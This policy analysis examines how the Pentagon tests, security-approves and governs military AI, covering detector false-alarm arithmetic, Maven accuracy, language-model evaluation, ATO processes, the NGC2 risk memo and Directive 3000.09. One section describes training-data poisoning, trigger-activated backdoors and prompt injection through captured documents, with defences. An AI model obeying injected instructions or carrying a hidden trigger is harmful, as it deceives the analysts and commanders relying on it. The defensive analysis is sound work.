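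In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) recommend stress tests with jamming, electronic warfare and enemy deception. They accept that testers cannot fully anticipate a clever opponent, so they also want systems that developers can change quickly when new behaviour appears.

There is some case for fielding models early and learning from use instead of testing them at length, since the Ukraine models improved only with data from that war. The National Academies note that some developers of self-driving cars selectively record moments when the software and the driver disagree, which is an efficient way to collect hard cases. Early fielding seems reasonable for a tool that only tells analysts where to look, as long as somebody records its mistakes. It is much harder to defend when a crew will act on the output without checking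 it.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even when a detector meets its requirement, most of its alerts can be wrong. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles and similar objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 99 of the 9,900 other objects, so only 90 of its 189 alerts, or 48 per cent, are right.

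The tool has performed as specified. There are 99 times as many other objects as launchers, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Statisticians call the share of launchers in the whole group the base rate.

A supplier could truthfully describe the same result as 98.9 per cent accuracy, because the tool classified 9,891 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Even a tool that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. When targets are rare, an accuracy figure is therefore almost worthless without the detection and false-alarm rates.

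The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and with the tool's settings, always for 10,000 objects.

| Launchers present | Detected | False alarms on the rest | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
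| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% nearly doubles the share of alerts that are correct. Developers can often reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the tool then usually misses more real targets. In the third row, it misses 30 launchers instead of 10. The commander should see these figures and make the choice, because it depends on whether missing a launcher or attacking the wrong object is worse.

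The last row bears on a military argument about the Pacific. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the view that forces could tolerate more errors at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the war zone and nearly everything remaining would be hostile. The arithmetic supports this up to a point, but the argument depends on civilians having left, and the detector's test score does not measure whether they have. Even when 99 per cent of alerts are correct, 50 of the alerts in the table are for objects that are not targets.

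A detector with mostly false alerts can still save a lot of time. If an analyst needs one minute per object, checking the 189 alerts in the first row takes just over three hours, while looking at all 10,000 objects takes about 167 hours. Somebody still has to check the alerts, because a staff that sent every one straight to a missile crew would attack the wrong object more than half the time.

### What tests have shown about Maven

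The base rate may explain why early reports of Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that a week into the first combat trials, the software was about 80 per cent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be true if the first covered all the objects the software classified and the second covered only its alerts. The terrain or an optimistic early count could also explain the difference.

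The best-known comparison with people comes from 18th Airborne Corps evaluations, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The figures go back to a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Its opening, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces, describes the same corps at work in North Carolina in 2020. The software scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

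Kane and Chaudhry do not say how many images the evaluation used, which objects it included or how long the analysts had. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 24 percentage points if there were 100 images for each side, but a possible one if there were only 20. They also give no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot work out from the 60 per cent how many of Maven's alerts were right.

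The trained analysts were wrong about one time in six, so a reasonable requirement would compare the software with the people it assists rather than with perfection. Manson says the Maven team at first had no human baseline and found it hard to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than people.

Some of the team thought the comparison was unfair because software can search areas that no human could cover. Suppose analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the imagery. If they identify 84 per cent of the targets they see, they find about 8 of every 100 in the region, while software that searches all the imagery with a 60 per cent success rate finds 60. This is a strong argument for using the software to search, but wider coverage does not help a commander who needs to identify one particular building already on the screen.

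The 60 per cent figure is more than two years old and is a poor guide to the software American forces used in Iran. It measured Maven's recognition models, which CSIS distinguishes from the Maven Smart System platform. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but gives no accuracy figure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that the agency has improved the accuracy of its Maven models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. The claim may well be right, given the extra data and retraining, but it comes from the agency that makes the models.

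Other recent evidence is less encouraging. From 2023 the Maven team collected many images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed General Caine that its models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want. On a vessel with a single camera, even a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated, partly because the models are difficult to fit to many different aircraft. Maven's models have probably improved most where the team has good satellite imagery and familiar targets, but confirming this would require a new public comparison with analysts.

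### Why language models are harder to test

The Pentagon's testing rules mainly suit models that sort images into known categories. As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense manual does not apply to generative AI, but it is to be updated when suitable procedures mature. The department's February 2025 guidebook describes the testing of generative models as "still in its infancy". The Pentagon has not waited for these methods before expanding its use of AI. On 1 May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, it increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

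Language models are hard to test partly because they can be used for many tasks. A launcher detector has one task, while a language model may both summarise intercepted messages and draft orders. A good score on summaries is weak evidence that the model drafts orders well, and testers cannot list in advance everything that users will ask. Models can also do things that nobody specifically trained them to do, so the guidebook says testers may need to find out which other tasks a model is reliable for.

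Language models also invent things fluently. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) that measures how often models do this. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of its short factual questions. When the questions concerned people or things that do not exist, the figure reached 94 per cent. Kane and Chaudhry do not name the models, and newer ones may do better. The rates also do not apply directly to a model that answers from reports it has been given. But because they vary so widely, one overall reliability figure would be misleading.

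Answers are slow to grade when a system can invent information. An analyst can often see the mistake when a detector labels a bus as a launcher. But an invented intelligence report may have a believable date, source and reference number, so a grader has to look up each one. A grader who checks only whether answers are plausible will give high marks to the answers most likely to deceive a user.

Military plans are harder still to grade, because many are what Pfaff calls mysteries, with no single right answer. Testers can still check objectively whether the aircraft have enough fuel, whether the weapon works in the forecast weather and whether the timings fit together. For the rest, they need expert judges, preferably several, who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. The Air Force's planning experiments partly took this approach by comparing how many usable plans people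 and software produced for the same kind of problem.

CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes testing AI systems like junior staff officers, on whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. An examiner might give a model an order to delay an enemy brigade, along with reports that partly contradict each other. Halfway through, the examiner would add a report showing that the main column is a decoy. A good model would lower its confidence, revise the plan and point out which of its assumptions had failed.

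Comparing models with junior officers helps in designing tests but is less helpful in interpreting the results. An officer who handles five difficult exercises well can probably handle a sixth, but a model may pass the same five and fail a sixth that differs only in wording. Colleagues will also keep observing the officer for years. An officer's mistake affects one headquarters, while a fault in a widely used model can appear in every headquarters on the same day. Testers would therefore need many versions of each exercise and would have to keep some secret, for the same reason that they withhold images from a detector's developers.

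Few exercises test how language models advise a military staff under realistic conditions. CSIS searched a large preprint site and found 54 benchmarking studies tied to language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. About 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. General tests mostly use fixed questions with clean data, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will advise a staff that has incomplete and deliberately misleading information.

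One exception is CSIS's own Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which uses international crisis scenarios to measure whether models tend to escalate or cooperate. Manson told Bateman that several studies had found that models tend to escalate. Results like these are useful for comparing models and warning users about a bias. They are harder to turn into a pass mark, because escalation is sometimes the right choice and a model's answer may depend on the options the scenario offers.

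CSIS also recommends what it calls uplift studies, in which staff do the same task with and without AI. Suppose 40 planners each write a plan, and 20 of them, chosen at random, use a language model. If that group finishes in 30 minutes instead of 60 but makes twice as many serious errors, the study has measured both the time saved and the increase in errors. Organisers could not learn either from the model's score alone. AI will not always save time. CSIS mentions a study in which software developers who used AI tools took longer over their tasks.

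### Who does the testing

Test agencies within the US armed services plan and run most operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the major ones and reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's staff roughly in half and allowed seven days for the change. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

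In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) put the cut higher, saying that the restructuring reduced the office's resources by 80 per cent. The two numbers may well measure different things, since "resources" could include money and support contractors. Schmidt and Guertin were the last two directors of the office, so they know its work well but also have a reason to defend it. The cut weakened the body that could tell Congress, independently of the programme's managers, that a system had failed, though it did not halve the number of people who run tests across the armed forces.

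In practice, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has taken on much of the work of assuring AI. Kane and Chaudhry say it began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. They conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale needed.

The department relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. Even without lying, a supplier can produce misleading results by choosing the questions its model answers best, publishing the best of several runs or testing a different version from the one a unit will receive. The withheld dataset is meant to prevent this for detectors, but the department has no equivalent for most military uses of language models.

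Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a pilot project that the Pentagon began with the company Scale AI in February 2024 to develop ways of evaluating models. Scale AI is also helping to build AI tools for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The memo proposes that the Pentagon lead the tests itself, require suppliers to take part before it awards a contract, and keep the results in a central repository. Its suggested budget increase of $10 million seems small for work that would have to cover many tasks and be repeated for new models.

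In its defence legislation for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress authorised three bodies that could help: a sandbox where testers can try out systems in a protected environment, an evaluation team drawn from several parts of the department, and a governance subcommittee that would assign responsibility for overseeing AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had established none of them as of 18 August 2026, and the deadlines for all three had passed. The same legislation ordered the creation of a university-based AI institute, but its main tasks are research and training, and it has no standing duty to evaluate models.

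Schmidt and Guertin do not accept that fewer tests would get software to units sooner, as supporters of faster adoption might argue. They say commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. Maven's first deployment partly supports them. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless, disconnected it, and came to use it only after a contractor had worked with them. However, the operators rejected it because it did not help them, so a certificate from a test office would not have changed their minds, though a trial with them beforehand might have.

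Testers can also work faster without weakening the test. In their 2026 paper, Schmidt and Guertin suggest that evidence from developmental tests should count towards operational findings when testers have validated it. Suppose an operational test requires 299 successful flights, and developmental testers have already completed 200 of them with ordinary crews in realistic conditions. At ten flights a week, the remaining 99 would take ten weeks, compared with 30 weeks for all 299. Counting the earlier flights would be justified only if they used the same version of the model and someone other than the supplier recorded the results.

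## Security approval for classified and military networks

A launcher detector that passes every performance test still cannot run on a military network until an official accepts the security risk and grants an authority to operate (ATO). The requirement exists because any new program can give an enemy a way into the network's other systems and data. Military users and suppliers often blame this requirement for slow fielding.

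### How officials grant an authority to operate

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the approval process. Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, turned that duty into a series of steps called the Risk Management Framework. After these steps, an authorising official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, decides whether to accept the risk. Outside firms can carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk.

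An Army programme office that wants to field the launcher detector must first find an authorising official whose powers cover that kind of system and learn what that official expects to see. The formal steps then follow.

1. **Categorise.** The office decides how sensitive the detector's information is, which determines how strict the requirements will be. Officials can interpret the categories differently. For sensitive but unclassified data, a stricter level applies if the detector counts as a "national security system", and commanders tend to regard their own systems as critical.
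2. **Select controls.** A control is a security requirement, such as encrypting stored images or closing the accounts of people who leave. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, of which several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems.
3. **Apply them.** Engineers configure the software, and the office writes procedures for its users and collects evidence of both. If the detector runs on a platform that already has approval, it may inherit more than 80 per cent of its controls. Out of 400, the office would then have fewer than 80 left to satisfy.
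4. **Assess.** An assessor reads the evidence, interviews staff and checks that the system matches its description. Practice varies enormously, from a physical audit to a conversation over the phone.
5. **Accept the risk.** The authorising official weighs the remaining weaknesses and approves the system, refuses it or sends the papers back. Approval can last up to three years, though a programme with only one year of funding may get only one year.
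6. **Monitor.** The office tracks changes and reports new weaknesses for as long as the system runs. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that programmes rarely achieve it and that officials often look again only when the approval expires.

An ATO covers a specific combination of people, procedures and technology used for one mission. A second unit that wants to use the same detector for a different job currently needs another approval. Using raw intelligence requires a further approval, because agencies usually hold it as Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that protects sources and methods, and a military official generally cannot accept risk on their behalf. A tool that combines drone video with intercepted signals may therefore need approval from both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

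### What approval shows

An authorization to operate (ATO) means that a responsible official judged the security risk acceptable for one version of a system and one use. The system may still have weaknesses, including some that the official knew about and accepted.

An ATO also provides almost no evidence of accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish whether a program would endanger its network from whether it does what its supplier claims. The detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were wrong 52 per cent of the time, could receive an ATO without any improvement, while a much more accurate detector could be denied one because anyone on the network could change its results.

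Security approval and accuracy testing depend on each other. If an intruder can alter the model or its images, an earlier accuracy test no longer describes the system in use, so testers rely on security controls to keep their results valid.

The value of an approval also depends on who assessed the system. Carroll describes "compliance theater", in which assessors complete a checklist without understanding the risks to the mission. Some assessors have asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service. An authorising official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and so may come to treat familiar, complete paperwork as a sign of good security.

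### How long approval takes

Nobody has reliable official figures on approval times. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data, overall or by stage, and found none. The available estimates come from people with different experiences and interests.

Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a time under six months. This appears to be the survey reported in *Policy says move faster* (2026), an article that Second Front Systems paid Defense One to carry. Second Front sells a platform for getting software through authorisation, so it benefits if buyers think the ordinary process is hopeless. It commissioned GovExec Intelligence to question 200 decision-makers involved in authorisations to operate, in what it calls a blind survey. The article gives the range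 as "12 to 18 months or longer", but does not explain how GovExec chose the respondents or from what point they measured the time.

No one who answered the question gave a time under six months. If the answers had come from 200 people chosen at random, the true share of decision-makers with faster approvals would probably be below 1.5 per cent. But Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, says in a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, that approvals in all three of the services he studied routinely take "three to six months or longer". The difference is too large to be due to chance.

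Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement over how long approval takes. According to Carroll, programme managers count from the award of the contract, contractors from when they receive clear requirements, and authorising officials from when a complete package arrives. Suppose the Army signs a contract in January, the contractor receives clear requirements in June, the complete package arrives in October and approval comes in December. The programme manager would count 11 months, the contractor six and the authorising official two.

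Security approval takes far longer for some projects. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an official website. Kane and Chaudhry report that accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, and more than two years for classified or complex ones.

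A plausible reading is that established programmes often get approval within six months of submitting complete papers, while newcomers wait a year or more from the start of their contracts. Even six months is well beyond the Pentagon's target. Courtney notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum called for new AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law.

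Much of the delay occurs before anyone examines the software. There is no public directory of authorising officials, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. At least one programme found an official with a backlog of more than a year. Programmes therefore look for any official willing to take them, which favours officials known for asking fewer questions.

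Incentives make the problem worse, because a breach can damage an authorising official's career but no mechanism holds the official accountable for a delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account, with no details that outsiders could check, but it shows why refusing approval is not automatically the safe choice, since units keep using the old version.

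Delay can also make classified networks less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company builds the same services for commercial, secret and top-secret customers, and that the time needed for compliance holds back more secure designs for government customers.

### Continuous authorisation, reciprocity and the Software Fast Track

Under continuous authorisation, an official approves the process that produces software updates, including the development tools, automatic tests and monitoring, so each significant update does not need a new approval. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained such an approval in 2018. Criteria that the Pentagon issued in 2024 require a programme to monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend against attacks and use development practices that build in security.

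Suppose a team finishes a correction every two weeks and each review takes three months. Under the old system, six more corrections would be ready before the first reached a user. With an approved process, each correction can go out once it passes the automatic checks.

There is fairly good evidence that continuous approval speeds up updates, but little evidence that it does so for new systems. Carroll finds that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day" or a 90-day approval concerns a programme that already had an authorising official, automatic tests and experience of the paperwork. The claims also cover only speed, and do not compare how often intruders succeed against systems under continuous and ordinary approval, which is what an official would most want to know. Participants in the roundtable behind ATARC's *Zero Trust, Zero Delays* (2026), a white paper produced with an industry partner,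 concluded that agencies' approach to risk had replaced technology as the main obstacle.

Reciprocity means using an existing security assessment instead of repeating it. If the Air Force has already assessed a system, an Army official can reuse the evidence and look only at what differs. This works best for unclassified cloud services, where a federal programme called FedRAMP assesses a service once and shares the results with other agencies. It works badly for military systems because officials want different controls and documents, and they often cannot see each other's files or even find out that an assessment exists. Courtney adds that an Army approval for a headquarters network does not carry over to field equipment, which needs a separate assessment.

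In Second Front's survey, 97 per cent of respondents thought that more reciprocity would shorten approvals. But 44 per cent called a presumption in favour of reciprocity largely "aspirational", and 9 per cent thought it impossible. These answers are more believable than the survey's timings because respondents can easily give an opinion, though the answers still support the sponsor's argument.

Some of the resistance to reusing another service's evidence is reasonable. The Air Force may have tested a camera for use on a guarded base, while the official reviewing its evidence has to approve the camera for use where an enemy could capture it. That difference justifies re-examining the physical risk, but programmes often redo the whole package.

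The Software Fast Track applies similar thinking to fast-changing software. Kane and Chaudhry describe it as a Pentagon initiative that treats continuous monitoring as safer than a review of one fixed version, but they give no figures for its effect on approval times or breaches. Without baseline data, any claim about how many months it has saved would be hard to test.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. According to the DoW CIO (the Pentagon's chief information officer), its principles include automation, continuous monitoring and reusing assessments "across systems". Carroll considers the construct too recent to judge. She sees more promise in a provision of the defence legislation for the 2026 fiscal year, which requires deadlines, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. The provision is the first reform to hold officials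 accountable for delays, and the reports could eventually supply the missing data, but it does not bind the intelligence agencies' authorising officials.

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, has gone further and recommended dropping all compliance checks before authorisation. Carroll objects that fining a contractor afterwards cannot undo a leak of sensitive data. She would publish a short list of critical controls that every system must meet, then replace much of the remaining checklist with AI "red teams", software that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. This would direct effort towards weaknesses that an enemy could use. It would also gather a lot of information about military vulnerabilities in one place, a danger Carroll acknowledges.

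### Risks that ordinary controls miss

Firewalls, passwords and code scans protect AI systems as they do other software, but they are less useful against dangers that come from what a model has learned or the text it reads. According to Courtney, the threats that Congress told the Pentagon to address in a new policy include model tampering, data leakage, hostile instructions and attacks through suppliers.

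An enemy who can add or relabel training images can poison a detector's training data, for example to teach it that launchers of a certain colour are lorries. An authorised engineer loads the files, and a normal scan finds nothing because they contain no virus. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each dataset came from, limiting who can change it and having independent analysts check a sample of the labels. Tests on images from a separate source may also expose the error. None of these measures works well if the enemy controls what the sensors see.

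Somebody with access to training can make a model behave normally except when a particular signal appears. Ordinary performance tests will probably miss this, because testers don't know which signal to include. Reading the program's code doesn't help much either, because the behaviour is spread across millions or billions of numbers in the model. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the model since its supplier signed it, but not that it was sound at the time. Buyers also need evidence about how the supplier trained it, tests that search for unusual behaviour, and limits on what the model can do if it misbehaves. A simpler danger is that some model files can run concealed code when opened. Scanning the files, or using formats that store only numbers, deals with most of that risk.

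Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text, and they do not always distinguish between the two. A captured document might include a line telling any AI that summarises it to leave out a certain brigade. This is called prompt injection. It matters particularly in intelligence work because much of the material comes from the enemy, who can send it without breaking into the network. Developers can filter suspicious text and train models to ignore such instructions, but neither method is complete, so it is safer to assume that some will get through. A model that can only read and summarise does less damage than one that can also send messages or delete files, and a person can approve any action with serious consequences.

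**Leakage between classification levels.** Armed forces keep secret and less secret networks apart and control what crosses between them. A model trained on secret reports may repeat parts of them to a user who lacks the right clearance. A search assistant can cause the same leak if it has wider access than the person asking. The usual defences are to keep a separate copy of the model and its records at each level, and to check the user's permissions before the model retrieves a document. Filtering the answer afterwards is weaker because a paraphrase can reveal a secret without using the original words.

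Few assessors have the skills to examine these risks. In Carroll's hypothetical case of an AI drone swarm, the assessor requests documents that the developers cannot produce because of how the model works, and the two sides spend weeks trying to understand each other. An official could then approve the system even though no one had tested it for hidden behaviour.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI systems and AI-written code

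The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), whose second version dates from July 2025, offers some help by fitting existing security requirements to AI systems. It keeps AI within the Risk Management Framework, so programmes do not face a wholly separate approval, but their AI systems enter the same queues and depend on the same assessors as other systems.

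In December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security and ordered a framework of security standards to extend the existing ones.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer instruction on using AI to write software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction encourages developers to use AI but classes the resulting code as "unverified input", which must go through the same kinds of review and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and the developers remain accountable for the result.

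Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If researchers later discover that a certain model tends to write an insecure login function, the Pentagon can use these records to find the programs that may contain it instead of having to search every program.

Other provisions aim to prevent leaks. Developers may not enter non-public code or documents into AI services that are outside the department's systems or lack its approval. MeriTalk reports that, for proprietary software, the AI service must meet the tailoring guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval, and its supplier must promise not to train outside models on government data or users' prompts.

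These rules seem sensible, but human review will limit how much time AI saves, as with AI-nominated targets. The instruction is too new for anyone to know whether the reviewers will keep up.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control memo

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) programme shows what a security review can find in a system built very quickly. NGC2 links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can share data and act on it faster. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division over 11 months, according to the Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Palantir and Microsoft were among the partners. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test within eight weeks of winning the contract.

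In a memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, told the Army to treat it as "very high risk". These details come mainly from a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

His most serious finding was that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. A supply clerk with a valid account could in principle have read classified targeting data, and so could an enemy who stole the clerk's password.

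The platform also kept no logs of what users did. Logs help investigators discover an intrusion and work out what the intruder read or changed. Without them, the open access was much more dangerous, and Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

The third problem was that the platform hosted applications from other companies that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity weaknesses in its code. Three more each had over 200 that still required assessment, so some of those may have been harmless. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

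These problems involved basic controls such as access rules, activity logs and code scans, rather than exotic AI attacks. Their absence would also undermine most defences against the newer threats. For example, an AI assistant that checks a user's permissions before retrieving a document protects nothing if every user has permission to see everything.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Even if true, that does not address the findings about access and logging across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the supplier sort the weaknesses by urgency and reduce them.

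The Army also said its fixes allowed the Ivy Sting exercise to go ahead on 15 September without delay, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a brief news summary from Particle.news.

If the Army's account is right, the review delayed the programme very little. Ten days passed between the memo and the exercise, whereas programmes spend many months on a full ATO. This is some evidence that a programme can undergo an early, blunt review and still develop quickly. But the evidence for the fixes comes mainly from the Army and its contractors, who wanted the programme to continue. An official can also accept more risk in an exercise on an American range than in a war, so the September exercise does not show that the prototype was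 ready for combat.

By summer 2026, the Army was describing a stricter process. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and that each application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams continue scanning afterwards, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it.

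This answers the finding about unvetted applications fairly directly. The automatic isolation also suggests that the Army can now see much more of what happens on the platform, although monitoring applications does not necessarily mean logging what each user opens. The Army has said less publicly about whether the platform now limits users to the data they need. An outside assessment that repeated Chiulli's checks would settle these questions.

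Soldiers have also influenced the controls. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters that troops once had to enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the suppliers for a single login, with further checks running in the background. Soldiers may share a device or stop using it if its controls are too awkward for combat, so the change could improve security as well as speed.

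In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer common to all versions of NGC2. The following month it tested NGC2 in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, and declared it ready to expand. Ellis called it "ready but not done". Some soldiers temporarily lost access because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that, according to officials, some of the systems in the test would not move forward, but the article did not name them.

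On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The Army will use the money to extend NGC2 to I Corps, whose units are spread across the Indo-Pacific and will often have weak or interrupted connections. Security staff who rely on continuous monitoring may be unable to monitor some devices for hours at a time. The number of programs to vet is also growing. In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

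## Who may approve use, and under which rules

An authority to operate allows software to run on a network. Separate decisions determine whether a headquarters may use the software to choose targets and whether a weapon may attack what the software finds. American rules give those decisions to different officials, depending mainly on whether the system is a weapon and who selects the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

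The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only what an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not say what level is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone circling over a town may have half an hour. But two officials can disagree about whether the same weapon meets the standard, and nothing in the text settles the matter.

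Pentagon officials sometimes describe the standard as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version does not require one either. A commander could exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and then release a weapon that finds the target itself.

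The directive's rules on limits and testing are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again after changes. If it uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The directive sets no failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, since the only way to eliminate the risk would be never to fire.

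Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look at the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials look at results. They must verify, among other things, that operators have shown they can use judgement with the finished weapon, that the tests covered possible enemy action, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings, and that lawyers have completed their review.

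Any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in a case of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review. The duties to test the weapon and to design it for human judgement are in other parts of the directive, so a weapon that skips the review should still be tested.

Outsiders cannot tell how long a review takes or how often it stops a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had avoided questions about this for months, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon still "largely unforthcoming". As a result, there is little public evidence that the review delays useful weapons or that it catches dangerous ones.

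### Why most targeting software avoids senior review

The senior review applies only to autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the "specific target group", that an operator has selected. It may find and identify possible targets, point them out and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

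The same launcher detector could therefore face very different rules, depending on what engineers connect it to.

| Arrangement | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks launchers in video for an analyst | Probably not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| Software points out launchers to an operator, who selects one for a drone to strike | Semi-autonomous weapon; the testing and human-judgement rules apply | No |
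| A drone searches an area and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A supervised ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles | Autonomous weapon, exempt as local defence | No |

The detector has the same error rate in each of the first three rows. The rules differ because in the first two rows a person can still catch the detector's mistakes before an attack, if there is time to check.

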